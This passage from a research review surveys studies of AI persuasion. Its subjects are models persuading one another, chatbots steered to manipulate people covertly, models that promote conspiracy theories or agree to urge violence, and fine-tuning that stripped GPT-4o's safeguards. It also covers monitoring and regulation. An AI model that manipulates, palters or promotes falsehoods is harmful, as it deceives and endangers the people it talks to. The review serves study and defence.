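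The scores also depend on whether the persuadee's ratings accurately reflect its position. Human annotators read 125 of the conversations and classified the persuadee's position as for, against or neutral, agreeing with its own rating 76% of the time. The researchers also had each persuadee pick its position from a list that repeated the exact claim. The choice was consistent with the rating at least 92% of the time for matters of opinion, but for false claims this ranged from 69% for Llama 3.3 70B to 98% for GPT-4o mini.

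One problem arose when Llama reported complete support for the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in your stomach, but explained that the idea could be a funny way to teach children about nutrition. In other conversations, the persuadee convinced the persuader instead, then reported agreeing with the persuader. The persuadee's rating fell when the final question restated the original claim.

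These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date, but newer models can still be persuaded. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models could sway one another, though the effect varied from pair to pair.

### Does persuasion affect later work?

Persuading a model about one subject might also change how it does unrelated work. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) first measured how often three small models changed their position on a controversial claim and kept the new position through eight unrelated questions.

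| | GPT-4.1 nano | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion tactic | 52% | 33% | 87% |
| Most effective tactic | 69% | 46% | 81% |

With the best tactic, GPT-4.1 nano changed its position only 18 percentage points more often than in the first row, where no tactic was used. Without that control, the model would look highly persuadable. Llama changed its position more often when no tactic was used. PMIYC has no comparable control group, but it did ask each model for its opinion several times. Llama 3.1 8B was again the unstable model. Its starting rating matched its most common rating only 16% of the time, so some of its apparent persuasion may be random variation.

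The researchers then gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 nano an unrelated job. For example, an agent that had read an argument about climate engineering might have to research ways to quit smoking. Some agents had a neutral exchange of the same length instead of an argument, and others had nothing added.

| Average | Nothing added | Neutral exchange | Persuasive exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on web research (seconds) | 83 | 61 | 96 |
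| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Time on coding (seconds) | 21 | 51 | 25 |

Jeong and colleagues emphasise that agents spent 56% longer on web research after persuasion than after a neutral exchange, and visited 16% more sites. But the researchers acknowledge that agents that had read a persuasive argument behaved much like agents given neither. The neutral exchange may therefore have caused the difference. Agents that changed their position also behaved much like those that didn't, and the work of more persuadable agents did not change more. The experiment is good evidence that earlier conversation affects later tasks, but weak evidence that being persuaded does.

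In a second, more informative test, the researchers skipped the persuasion and inserted a statement just before the web task that the agent believed the claim, disbelieved it or was neutral. The believing agents made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for the disbelieving agents and 4.3 for the neutral ones. They also opened fewer pages. An assigned position can therefore affect unrelated work. Here, assigned belief reduced the amount of research, whereas the persuasive exchange had increased it relative to the neutral exchange. Someone who read only the finished report might not notice either change, so an auditor would need the agent's record of searches and sources.

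### Persuasion between agents

Companies increasingly have several agents work on the same problem, and an agent that makes a mistake can persuade the others to accept it. *Reasoning or Rambling?* tested this by having one model argue for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that another model had already answered correctly. Some of the models were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

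Reasoning helped both persuaders and persuadees. When the persuader also sent its reasoning, its success rate rose by 21 percentage points on average. Persuadees with reasoning switched on accepted wrong answers 3 to 10 points less often. To find out why the persuader's reasoning was persuasive, the researchers replaced it with other text.

| Sent along with the argument | Persuadees who accepted the wrong answer |
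|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| The persuader's working | 66% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62% |
| Random text of the same length | 62% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 71% |
| Another model's working on the same question | 32% |

Meaningless filler produced about four fifths of the gain from real working, and repeating the conclusion did better than either. This fits Moore and colleagues' finding that simulated persuadees gave in to a program that only repeated its claim. Content still mattered, since another model's working made the argument less persuasive, perhaps because that working contradicted the conclusion. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one option D, so a preference for certain letters may have affected the percentages, but probably not the differences between them.

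The persuadees seem to have relied more on the conclusion and on confident phrases than on the reasoning in between. When the researchers hid the words the persuadee gave most weight to, persuasion dropped sharply. A prompt that helped persuadees detect misleading arguments made them more resistant without retraining.

In chains of agents, where each persuades the next, influence sometimes grew and sometimes shrank down the chain. A company therefore can't predict how errors will spread through a team of agents just by testing them in pairs.

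An AI that appears to be persuaded can also influence the people watching. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with a chatbot that encouraged better habits. For most of them, a companion AI called Yuu also joined the chat and began by raising doubts. In some groups, Yuu was instructed to appear persuaded in the third of five exchanges, while in another it stayed unconvinced throughout. The table shows how much more people's attitudes improved, on a five-point scale, than in the group where Yuu stayed unconvinced.

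| Group | Extra improvement |
|---|---|
| Yuu came round, after chatting with the person beforehand | 0.63 |
| No companion | 0.36 |
| Yuu came round, without chatting beforehand | 0.20 |

People who saw Yuu resist persuasion changed least, and the difference from people with no companion was statistically significant. Neither group that saw Yuu become persuaded changed significantly more than people with no companion. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that a sceptical AI can reduce persuasion than that a persuaded one can increase it. Participants had also practised rating how far Yuu accepted persuasion, which may have led them to pay unusual attention to Yuu.

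### Why a model can't always yield or always resist

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a museum now closes on Mondays. The user is right, and the model's information is out of date. Another user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false. A model that always yields, or never does, will be wrong about one of these claims.

Yielding too easily is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The survey by Bozdag and colleagues cites evidence that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to one that corrects their mistake, and that models trained to predict human preferences often rate the sycophantic answer higher too. Training a chatbot to earn good ratings can therefore teach it to yield. Persuasive wording can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which gives developers another reason to build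 models that resist persuasion.

A test that uses only arguments for wrong answers, or only arguments for right ones, will reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. One partner then argues for a wrong answer whenever the model is right, and another argues for the right answer whenever the model is wrong. The table shows how many answers are correct afterwards.

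| Model | With the misleading partner | With the helpful partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 0 | 100 |
| Never yields | 70 | 70 |
| Yields to 20% of bad arguments and 80% of good ones | 56 | 94 |

A developer who tested only with the misleading partner would choose the model that can't be corrected, while testing only with the helpful partner would lead them to choose the model that accepts every claim its partner makes.

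Even without judging the argument itself, a model could do better by considering how reliable each side is. Suppose it is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, and a source that makes independent mistakes is right 90% of the time. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

chance that the source is right = (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.34 = 79%

The model should then yield. If the source were right only half the time, the same calculation would give 30%, and the model should keep its answer. In practice, a model often has little information about how reliable a stranger or an unfamiliar agent is.

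### Training a model to yield selectively

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to train this kind of judgement. Their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, starts with two models discussing a question that has a known answer. At each turn, the program tries several possible replies and continues the conversation from each, producing a tree of dialogues.

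Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Australia, and the first says Sydney while the second says Canberra. The first model could accept Canberra or defend Sydney. If the conversation ends on Canberra more often after it accepts, the training data marks accepting as the better reply. In another dialogue, the model starts with Canberra and its partner argues for Sydney, so holding firm becomes the better reply. Preference optimisation then trains the model to favour the better reply in each pair, which rewards yielding or resisting only when it leads to the correct answer.

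Training a model only to resist bad arguments or only to accept good ones made it worse at the other. The balanced method made models less likely to accept misinformation or to abandon a correct answer when merely challenged, and it did best on a mixture of good and bad arguments. Dialogues between models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were also useful for training models with 70 billion, so the training data takes less compute to produce.

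The training also helped models work together. Before training, when a stronger and a weaker model discussed a question, the pair could perform like either one depending on which answered first. After training, the order mattered less, and the stronger model consistently raised the weaker one's performance.

This training requires an answer key to identify which branches of the tree ended in the correct answer. Rewarding the two models for agreeing would not replace it, since they could agree on a wrong answer such as Sydney. A model may also learn to rely on facts from its earlier training, which would help with capital cities but not with the museum's new opening hours. A useful further test would use facts that changed after the model was trained, with some sources giving accurate information and others not.

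Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, extended tests of resistance to persuasion to cover medical questions and social bias. They also tried training models to recognise persuasive tactics while keeping their correct answers. Resistance alone isn't enough, because a model that advises doctors should ignore a confident but mistaken colleague and also change its advice when someone points out an allergy it had missed.

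### Could the three roles train one another?

"Generative adversarial persuasion" is the survey's proposal to train a persuader, a persuadee and a judge together. The name refers to generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fake data, such as images, another learns to tell it from real data, and each improves because the other does.

Training the persuadee alongside the persuader would keep exposing the persuadee to new arguments, and it could correct each weakness as the persuader found it. Liu and colleagues rewarded a persuader after every turn and kept its persuadee and judge fixed during training. This is simpler, but the persuader can learn the weaknesses of one particular opponent, which never learns to resist.

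Unlike a program that detects fake images, which can learn from real ones, a persuasion judge has no supply of arguments that everyone accepts as legitimate. If it learns only from the other two models, all three could come to treat long, confident messages as good arguments, and their scores would rise while their reasoning got worse.

The persuader and persuadee also shouldn't always be opponents. When the persuader is right, both benefit if the persuadee changes its mind. A persuadee rewarded for resisting every attempt would learn to be stubborn. To avoid this, the persuader would need to argue for true claims in some conversations and false ones in others, and the persuadee's reward would need to depend on whether the claim is true. This is close to Persuasion-Balanced Training and also requires questions with known correct answers.

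The judge would also need a way to check facts. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiments, the judge had a fixed list of evidence, but in an open conversation a judge would have to look facts up or leave some claims unchecked.

The proposal seems most promising for factual questions with reliable sources. Researchers could start there and regularly test the persuadee on arguments written by people and by models that took no part in the training. If the persuadee improved only against its training partner, it would have learned to beat one opponent without becoming a better judge of arguments.

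### When there is no correct answer

Models tend to be easier to persuade on questions of opinion than on questions of fact. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in moral dilemmas. The two most susceptible models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, together changed their decision in almost half of the ambiguous cases, while persuasion mostly failed in clear ones. That may be reasonable, because a close decision should be easier to change. But the result doesn't show whether the models responded to good reasons or to pressure.

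Researchers could test how a model changes its position on contested questions without deciding which position it should reach. For example, they could ask a model to rate its support for banning cars from a city centre, then give it one argument for the ban and one against.

- The order of the two arguments should not affect the final rating. If the model always ends up closer to whichever side spoke last, it is following the speaker.
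- Hearing the same argument three times should have no more effect than hearing it once.
- Padding an argument with empty text should not make it more persuasive.
- If one argument relies on a traffic figure that turns out to be wrong, correcting the figure should change the rating.

The last test is necessary because a model that ignored every argument would pass the other three. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* points out that most studies have one persuader and one persuadee. Tests like these would be easier to run if the model received arguments from two sides, as a court does.

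A model could pass all four tests and still weigh shopkeepers' income differently than a resident would. Arguments can't always settle such differences, so a chatbot that answers the public might do better to explain what each side values than to report its own rating.

An agent that acts for someone also has to choose, and whether it should yield depends partly on who is speaking. If a user tells a shopping agent that animal welfare matters more to them than price, the agent should accept this without an argument, because the user decides how to spend their money. If a seller's agent makes an excellent case for the same priority, the shopping agent can pass the case on to the user, but it shouldn't change what it buys.

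## When does AI persuasion become manipulation, and what limits it?

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, in which persuasion bypasses or overrides someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, in which the person ends up worse off. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot that scares a smoker into quitting with invented facts does process harm, even though the smoker benefits. Sound arguments can still lead to outcome harm, for example if a chatbot uses them to persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal and the child turns out to be allergic to an ingredient.

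On this view manipulation always does some harm, although other moral considerations can outweigh it. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because developers can act on it more easily. A developer can see from a conversation that the chatbot made a threat. It is harder to tell from the conversation what the outcome will be, since advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect manipulation to produce worse outcomes in general, because people choose badly when they can't think a choice through.

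### Three hard cases

Threats and lies are easy to classify, but many persuasive methods are not. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 25 true facts in favour of a new railway and none against it. Each fact is relevant evidence, as in rational persuasion. But presenting only the favourable facts is cherry-picking, which El-Sayed and colleagues list among the features that can contribute to harmful persuasion.

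Rational persuasion also has to be open about its aim. A chatbot that says it will argue only for the railway meets this condition, but one that poses as a neutral adviser does not. When the listener knows the chatbot is arguing one side, they can allow for the arguments it leaves out, as the judge does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example. Listeners can examine the reasons only to a degree, since nobody can check 25 claims in a ten-minute chat.

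An emotional appeal for a good cause can persuade without manipulating, since El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. Donors who read PersuaBot's true story of two injured sisters learn something about what their money does, whereas the story of the invented girl would have deceived them. Whether an appeal is manipulative depends on its method, however good the cause.

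Appeals to guilt are harder to classify. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts an appeal to fear as manipulative only if it exaggerates or invents a danger. Its definition of an appeal to guilt has no such condition and covers any attempt to make people feel they are acting badly, even by doing nothing. "Children will go hungry this winter if nobody gives" could therefore count as manipulation even if it is true.

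In the last case, a chatbot with a hidden sponsor recommends a mattress because the manufacturer has paid for the recommendation. Everything it says is true and the mattress is good, so there is no outcome harm. There is process harm, because the customer would have given the advice less weight, or looked elsewhere, if they had known about the payment. This is the clearest of the three cases in principle, but it is the hardest to detect in practice because a transcript would look like honest advice.

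### Does a model that manipulates more also persuade more?

Akbulut and colleagues tested a version of the hidden sponsor on 10,101 people in nine experiments, which covered policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. In the policy experiments, people considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum of money between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some users groggy and a slower one that doesn't.

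Everyone first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- Information cards: people read short arguments that favoured one option.
- Covert goal: people chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to steer them towards one option, without deceiving them or inventing facts.
- Explicit steering: people chatted with the same model, but its hidden instructions also told it to use particular manipulative techniques.

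Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it by giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign group, staking extra money on their investment strategy, or paying for a trial of a supplement. The researchers had made up all of these and told participants so at the end.

The table shows what share of the people who started on the other side switched sides, and what share of all participants committed money. The percentages come from the paper's participant counts.

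| Result | Information cards | Covert goal | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues found that the effect on beliefs was large in finance, smaller in policy and inconsistent in health. With explicit steering, the odds of switching sides were 3.4 times as high as with the cards in finance, 2.1 times in policy and 1.4 times in health. The odds of committing money were 1.5 times as high in finance, 1.25 times in policy and 1.16 times in health, but only the finance result was clearly more than chance. The chatbots also got more people to sign a petition in the policy experiments, about 40% compared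 with 34%. They made no detectable difference to how many people asked to speak to a financial or health adviser.

The cards were one-sided too, so the table shows how much more effect a chatbot has than a one-sided card, which is less than its full effect. The finance result for money is ambiguous because people staked their bonus on whichever strategy they chose. Someone who rejected the chatbot's advice and felt surer of their own plan would also raise the figure.

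On health topics, the chatbot with only a covert goal did worse than the cards at strengthening the views of people who already leaned toward the position it was promoting. Participants found it repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the same chatbot in the policy experiments. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The cards may also have been unusually effective because they looked like reviews from other users.

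The study's main finding is that how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) did not reliably predict how far it succeeds in changing beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot with explicit steering and 8.8% of replies from the chatbot with only a covert goal. The explicitly steered chatbot switched 49% of its opponents and the other switched 46%, a difference that could be chance.

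Manipulation may still work sometimes. In health, explicit steering got significantly more people to switch than the covert goal did. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how much more the chatbot manipulated people in health.

People changed their views less when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. A chatbot may use guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped.

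Counting manipulative phrases won't show how much influence a model has, so a developer has to measure both. A goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation, as the 8.8% shows. When language models played the participants, the share of replies with a manipulative technique rose to 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% with a covert goal, another sign that simulations can mislead.

### Can a chatbot spread false beliefs as easily as it corrects them?

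Akbulut and colleagues chose questions without a clear right answer, so their study can't show whether people ended up believing something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a language model that argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified about 91% of the theories as false.

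| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the difference between raising and lowering belief could be due to chance. The experiments had no control group, but earlier ones with the same design found almost no change in belief among people who talked to an AI about something else.

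Arguing for the truth had some advantage in the first experiment. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with only 7% of those who heard the case for it. But people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and came away trusting AI more. They may have liked it better because it agreed with something they already half believed.

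Everyone who had talked to a misleading chatbot then had a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their certainty rose to 99% after the conversation with GPT-4o and fell to 10% after the correction.

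Corrections are unlikely to work as well outside an experiment. The experiment's corrections came within minutes, reached every participant, answered the claims each person had heard, and included a disclosure that the first chatbot had misled them. People misled by a real campaign may never receive a correction or learn that they were misled.

### What does an instruction to be truthful achieve?

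In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues added an instruction for the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims in conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the harmful effect fell by roughly two thirds. The model was about as good as before at arguing against them.

Part of the improvement came from the model changing sides. In 15% of the conversations it failed to argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, it had about 64% of its former effect, or 7.6 points. Combining the two gives roughly the average that the researchers observed:

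0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.3

So weaker arguments explain a little over half of the drop from 11.9 points, and conversations that went the other way explain the rest.

This may seem to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that inaccurate claims made models no more persuasive about politics. A likely explanation is that most political issues have facts on both sides, so a model can replace a false claim with a true one. Fewer facts support a false conspiracy theory, so a model that has to be accurate soon runs short of material.

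Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the chatbots that promoted a theory still raised belief by 5 to 12 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a chatbot could support the theory about aircraft by mentioning that governments have experimented with changing the weather. A fact-checker checking each claim would pass this one because it is true.

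The instruction also has an obvious weakness as a safeguard. Whoever writes the chatbot's prompt can leave it out.

### Will a model agree to mislead people?

A safeguard built into the model is harder to leave out. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it complied in 21% of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, so people's belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied in between 88% and 97% of conversations. About 41% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, compared with more than 80% of Grok's and Gemini's.

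Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) looked at more extreme subjects in *It's the Thought that Counts*. Their test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, prompts a model to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to calls for violence. A second model judges whether the first one tried to persuade the user, not whether it succeeded, and agreed with human raters 84% of the time.

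The study exposed a gap in how companies had trained their models. GPT-4o refused every request to help with 100 seriously harmful acts, such as planning a mass murder. But when the researchers asked it to persuade someone else to commit the same acts, it tried in 59 cases. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30% of cases, while OpenAI's o3 and some smaller models almost always refused. Developers can therefore train models to refuse these requests, but a very capable model won't necessarily refuse without that training. *CogManip* reached a similar conclusion from simulated conversations with 13 models. Several of the most capable ones scored high for manipulation, but GPT-5.4 did not.

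Developers responded to Kowal and colleagues' results, but the improvement did not always last. FAR.AI, the research organisation that led the study, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that updated models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made far fewer attempts at persuasion after the companies saw the findings. A February 2026 follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request.

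Refusals also tend to cover only particular subjects. Anthropic's recent models almost never argued for terrorism, yet Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations. Further training can remove refusals. Kowal and colleagues used OpenAI's own customisation service to train GPT-4o to ignore its safeguards, and it then attempted persuasion in at least 93% of cases on each of five subjects, including torture and human trafficking. Someone with fewer skills could switch to a more compliant model, so the strictest company's refusals do little to stop a determined propagandist.

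### Disclosure and monitoring

Another common proposal is to make chatbots identify themselves as AI. This prevents one kind of deception, but there is little evidence that it makes people harder to persuade. The voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their views. In Tomaino's studies, people who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less.

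Telling people what a chatbot is trying to achieve and who is paying for it would help them more than telling them it is a machine. The mattress buyer probably knows that the adviser is a machine, but also needs to know that the manufacturer has paid for it. Even this disclosure might not reduce the effect much, since Velez and colleagues' chatbot shifted people's views a good deal when it argued openly. Disclosure can still be worthwhile if it gives people a fair chance to judge the argument, though it doesn't tell them which facts the chatbot has left out.

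Monitoring is the main safeguard after release. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using language models to classify manipulative replies, either prompting an existing model or training one for the purpose. They also suggest training the chatbot on human feedback and studying its internal workings for signs of manipulation. Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiments showed that penalizing forbidden techniques during training can reduce their use, though persuasiveness also falls.

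How far a monitor can be trusted depends on the examples used to check it. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 human annotations to assess their judge, but trusted it only on public policy, the subject of the conversations they had checked. A bank or a health service would need to repeat that work with its own conversations. The text may show no trace of paltering or hidden payments, and it does not show outcome harm, which may appear only months later. Nobody monitors the conversations when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

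### What the developers promise

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework, the Preparedness Framework. The company now handles persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

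Fortune (2025) reported mixed reactions to the change. One critic called it a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI cared mainly about revenue. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable, because manipulation is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with chemical weapons. Automated persuasion tests agree poorly with one another, which partly supports the researcher's view. But Akbulut and colleagues have since shown that a company can run a large test with people.

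Manipulation has returned to OpenAI's commitments through the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four serious risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control over AI. It describes levels of danger for every risk except manipulation, for which it calls the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before it. The framework's examples of severe harm also fit manipulation poorly, since they involve more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and a manipulated election might involve neither.

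In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, so the position may change again.

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the threshold as exploratory and presents Akbulut and colleagues' study as part of the work behind it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* summarises the April 2026 version, which keeps the category.

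The definition doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial. Testing a model's influence is also different from restricting what it will do. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, but the same model complied with almost every request in FAR.AI's follow-up.

Anthropic has covered harmful manipulation since December 2025 in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California's law and other regulations. This framework is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. All three companies now list manipulation as a serious risk, but OpenAI and Anthropic do so in documents they wrote for regulators.

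### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI outright. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a draft from 2023, whose main conditions remain in the final text. All of them have to be met:

- The system uses techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour, or does distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
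- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is likely to.

The ban therefore applies only where there is both process harm and outcome harm. A chatbot that tricks a pensioner out of their savings would meet every condition. The sponsored mattress case would fall outside the ban because the customer got a good mattress. A covert campaign that changed votes in a referendum is harder to classify, since a court would have to decide what significant harm a voter, or the country, had suffered.

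Small harms to many people are another difficulty. Suppose a shopping chatbot deceives a million customers into overpaying by £5 each. No customer has suffered significant harm individually, but together they have lost £5 million. The draft mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could try to add the losses up. Akbulut and colleagues say one reason to measure effects below the Act's threshold is that such harms may add up.

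A regulator would also have to show that the chatbot changed people's decisions. An experiment can show that the chatbot influenced customers on average, but not which customers would have chosen differently without it. That average may be enough to show that harm is likely when a company has millions of users, but it probably isn't enough to prove one person's complaint.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its chapter on safety and security gives developers a way to meet their legal duties under the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It requires them to look for serious risks before anyone is harmed.

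The Code leaves much of the judgement to developers. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply with the Code, and for manipulation it relies mainly on monitoring after release. The European Commission is responsible for deciding whether that is enough. The Code's focus on the most advanced models also suits this risk poorly, because smaller models can be persuasive too, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed with a small Llama model.

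### The case against strict limits

Strict limits would also stop persuasion that people want or benefit from. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that many people pay for such persuasion, as in weight-loss programmes, educational coaching and help learning a skill. Claude raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. An emergency service might one day use a chatbot to persuade people to leave before a wildfire arrives.

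The strongest evidence for useful persuasion concerns false beliefs. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After a conversation with a model that argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. Models that argued for the theory changed private beliefs about as much, but raised the proportion willing to post in its favour by no more than nine points, which could be due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If this holds for real posts, chatbots that correct false beliefs could help public debate more than equally persuasive chatbots that spread them would harm it.

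*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to theories about events still in progress. A rule that barred chatbots from discussing conspiracy theories at all would prevent both uses.

Honest persuaders lose little from a ban on invented facts, false identities and hidden sponsors. When GPT-4o and PersuaBot argued for good causes, being accurate did not make them much less persuasive. A ban on emotional appeals or one-sided arguments would hinder honest persuaders much more, because charities, doctors and lawyers all use them openly.

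Truthfulness rules work best where the facts settle the question, as they do for most conspiracy theories. Facts can't settle political questions such as whether a city should ban cars. If a company decided which political arguments its chatbot may make, the company would gain a good deal of influence. For such questions, requiring disclosure of the chatbot's goal and sponsor is safer than restricting the positions it can argue for.

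Consent also matters. A person who signs up for a stop-smoking coach has asked for pressure, and may welcome daily reminders and blunt warnings that would be intrusive from a stranger. They have not agreed to invented statistics, or to a coach that recommends a brand of nicotine patch because the manufacturer pays it.

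## Is AI persuasion fair to different people and different sides?

Fairness in AI persuasion can mean at least three things:

- whether a system affects some groups of people more than others, or serves them worse
- whether a model argues equally well for opposing sides
- whether everyone in a contest, such as an election, can use an equally persuasive system

A persuasive system can be fair to both sides of a debate and still be unfair to some people. For example, a chatbot might argue equally well for and against a new airport but work properly only in English, so it would serve residents who speak other languages badly.

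### Are some groups easier to persuade?

The manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are among the few to compare countries. Outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus, but less likely to become more certain of their original view.

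These comparisons don't show that AI has more power over people in India. They combine everyone in a country, including the control group, who read information cards and never spoke to the model. Suppose equal numbers of people read cards and chat with a model, and these shares then sign a petition:

| | After cards | After chatting | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Country B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

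Country B produced more signatures, but the chatbot made a difference only in country A. The materials also varied, since people considered policies from their own country and the policy bonus was $3, £3 or ₹180. The study gives good reason not to assume that results from one country hold in another, but it doesn't show which country's citizens are most vulnerable.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders on British policy issues, dividing the people being persuaded into 49 overlapping groups based on 14 characteristics. AI was more persuasive by a statistically significant margin in 45 of the groups. Its lead did not detectably vary with any demographic characteristic, but it did vary with people's initial views and their knowledge of the issue. The lead was 8.7 points among people initially fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 among those initially fairly favourable,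 partly because the second group had less room to move. It was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

Two age groups can differ in their vulnerability to AI persuasion even if AI outperforms human persuaders by the same margin in both. Suppose AI moves older people by 18 points and human persuaders move them by 12, while the figures for younger people are 8 and 2. AI's lead is six points in both groups, but it moves older people more than twice as far. To compare vulnerability, researchers would have to report AI's effect against the control group separately for each age group.

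*Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025; cited in the survey by Bozdag and colleagues) examines misinformation and demographic differences in exchanges between people and language models. Research on such differences needs real participants, because a model told to play a 70-year-old woman may reproduce a stereotype, and simulations of people can be unreliable even when the model is given their background.

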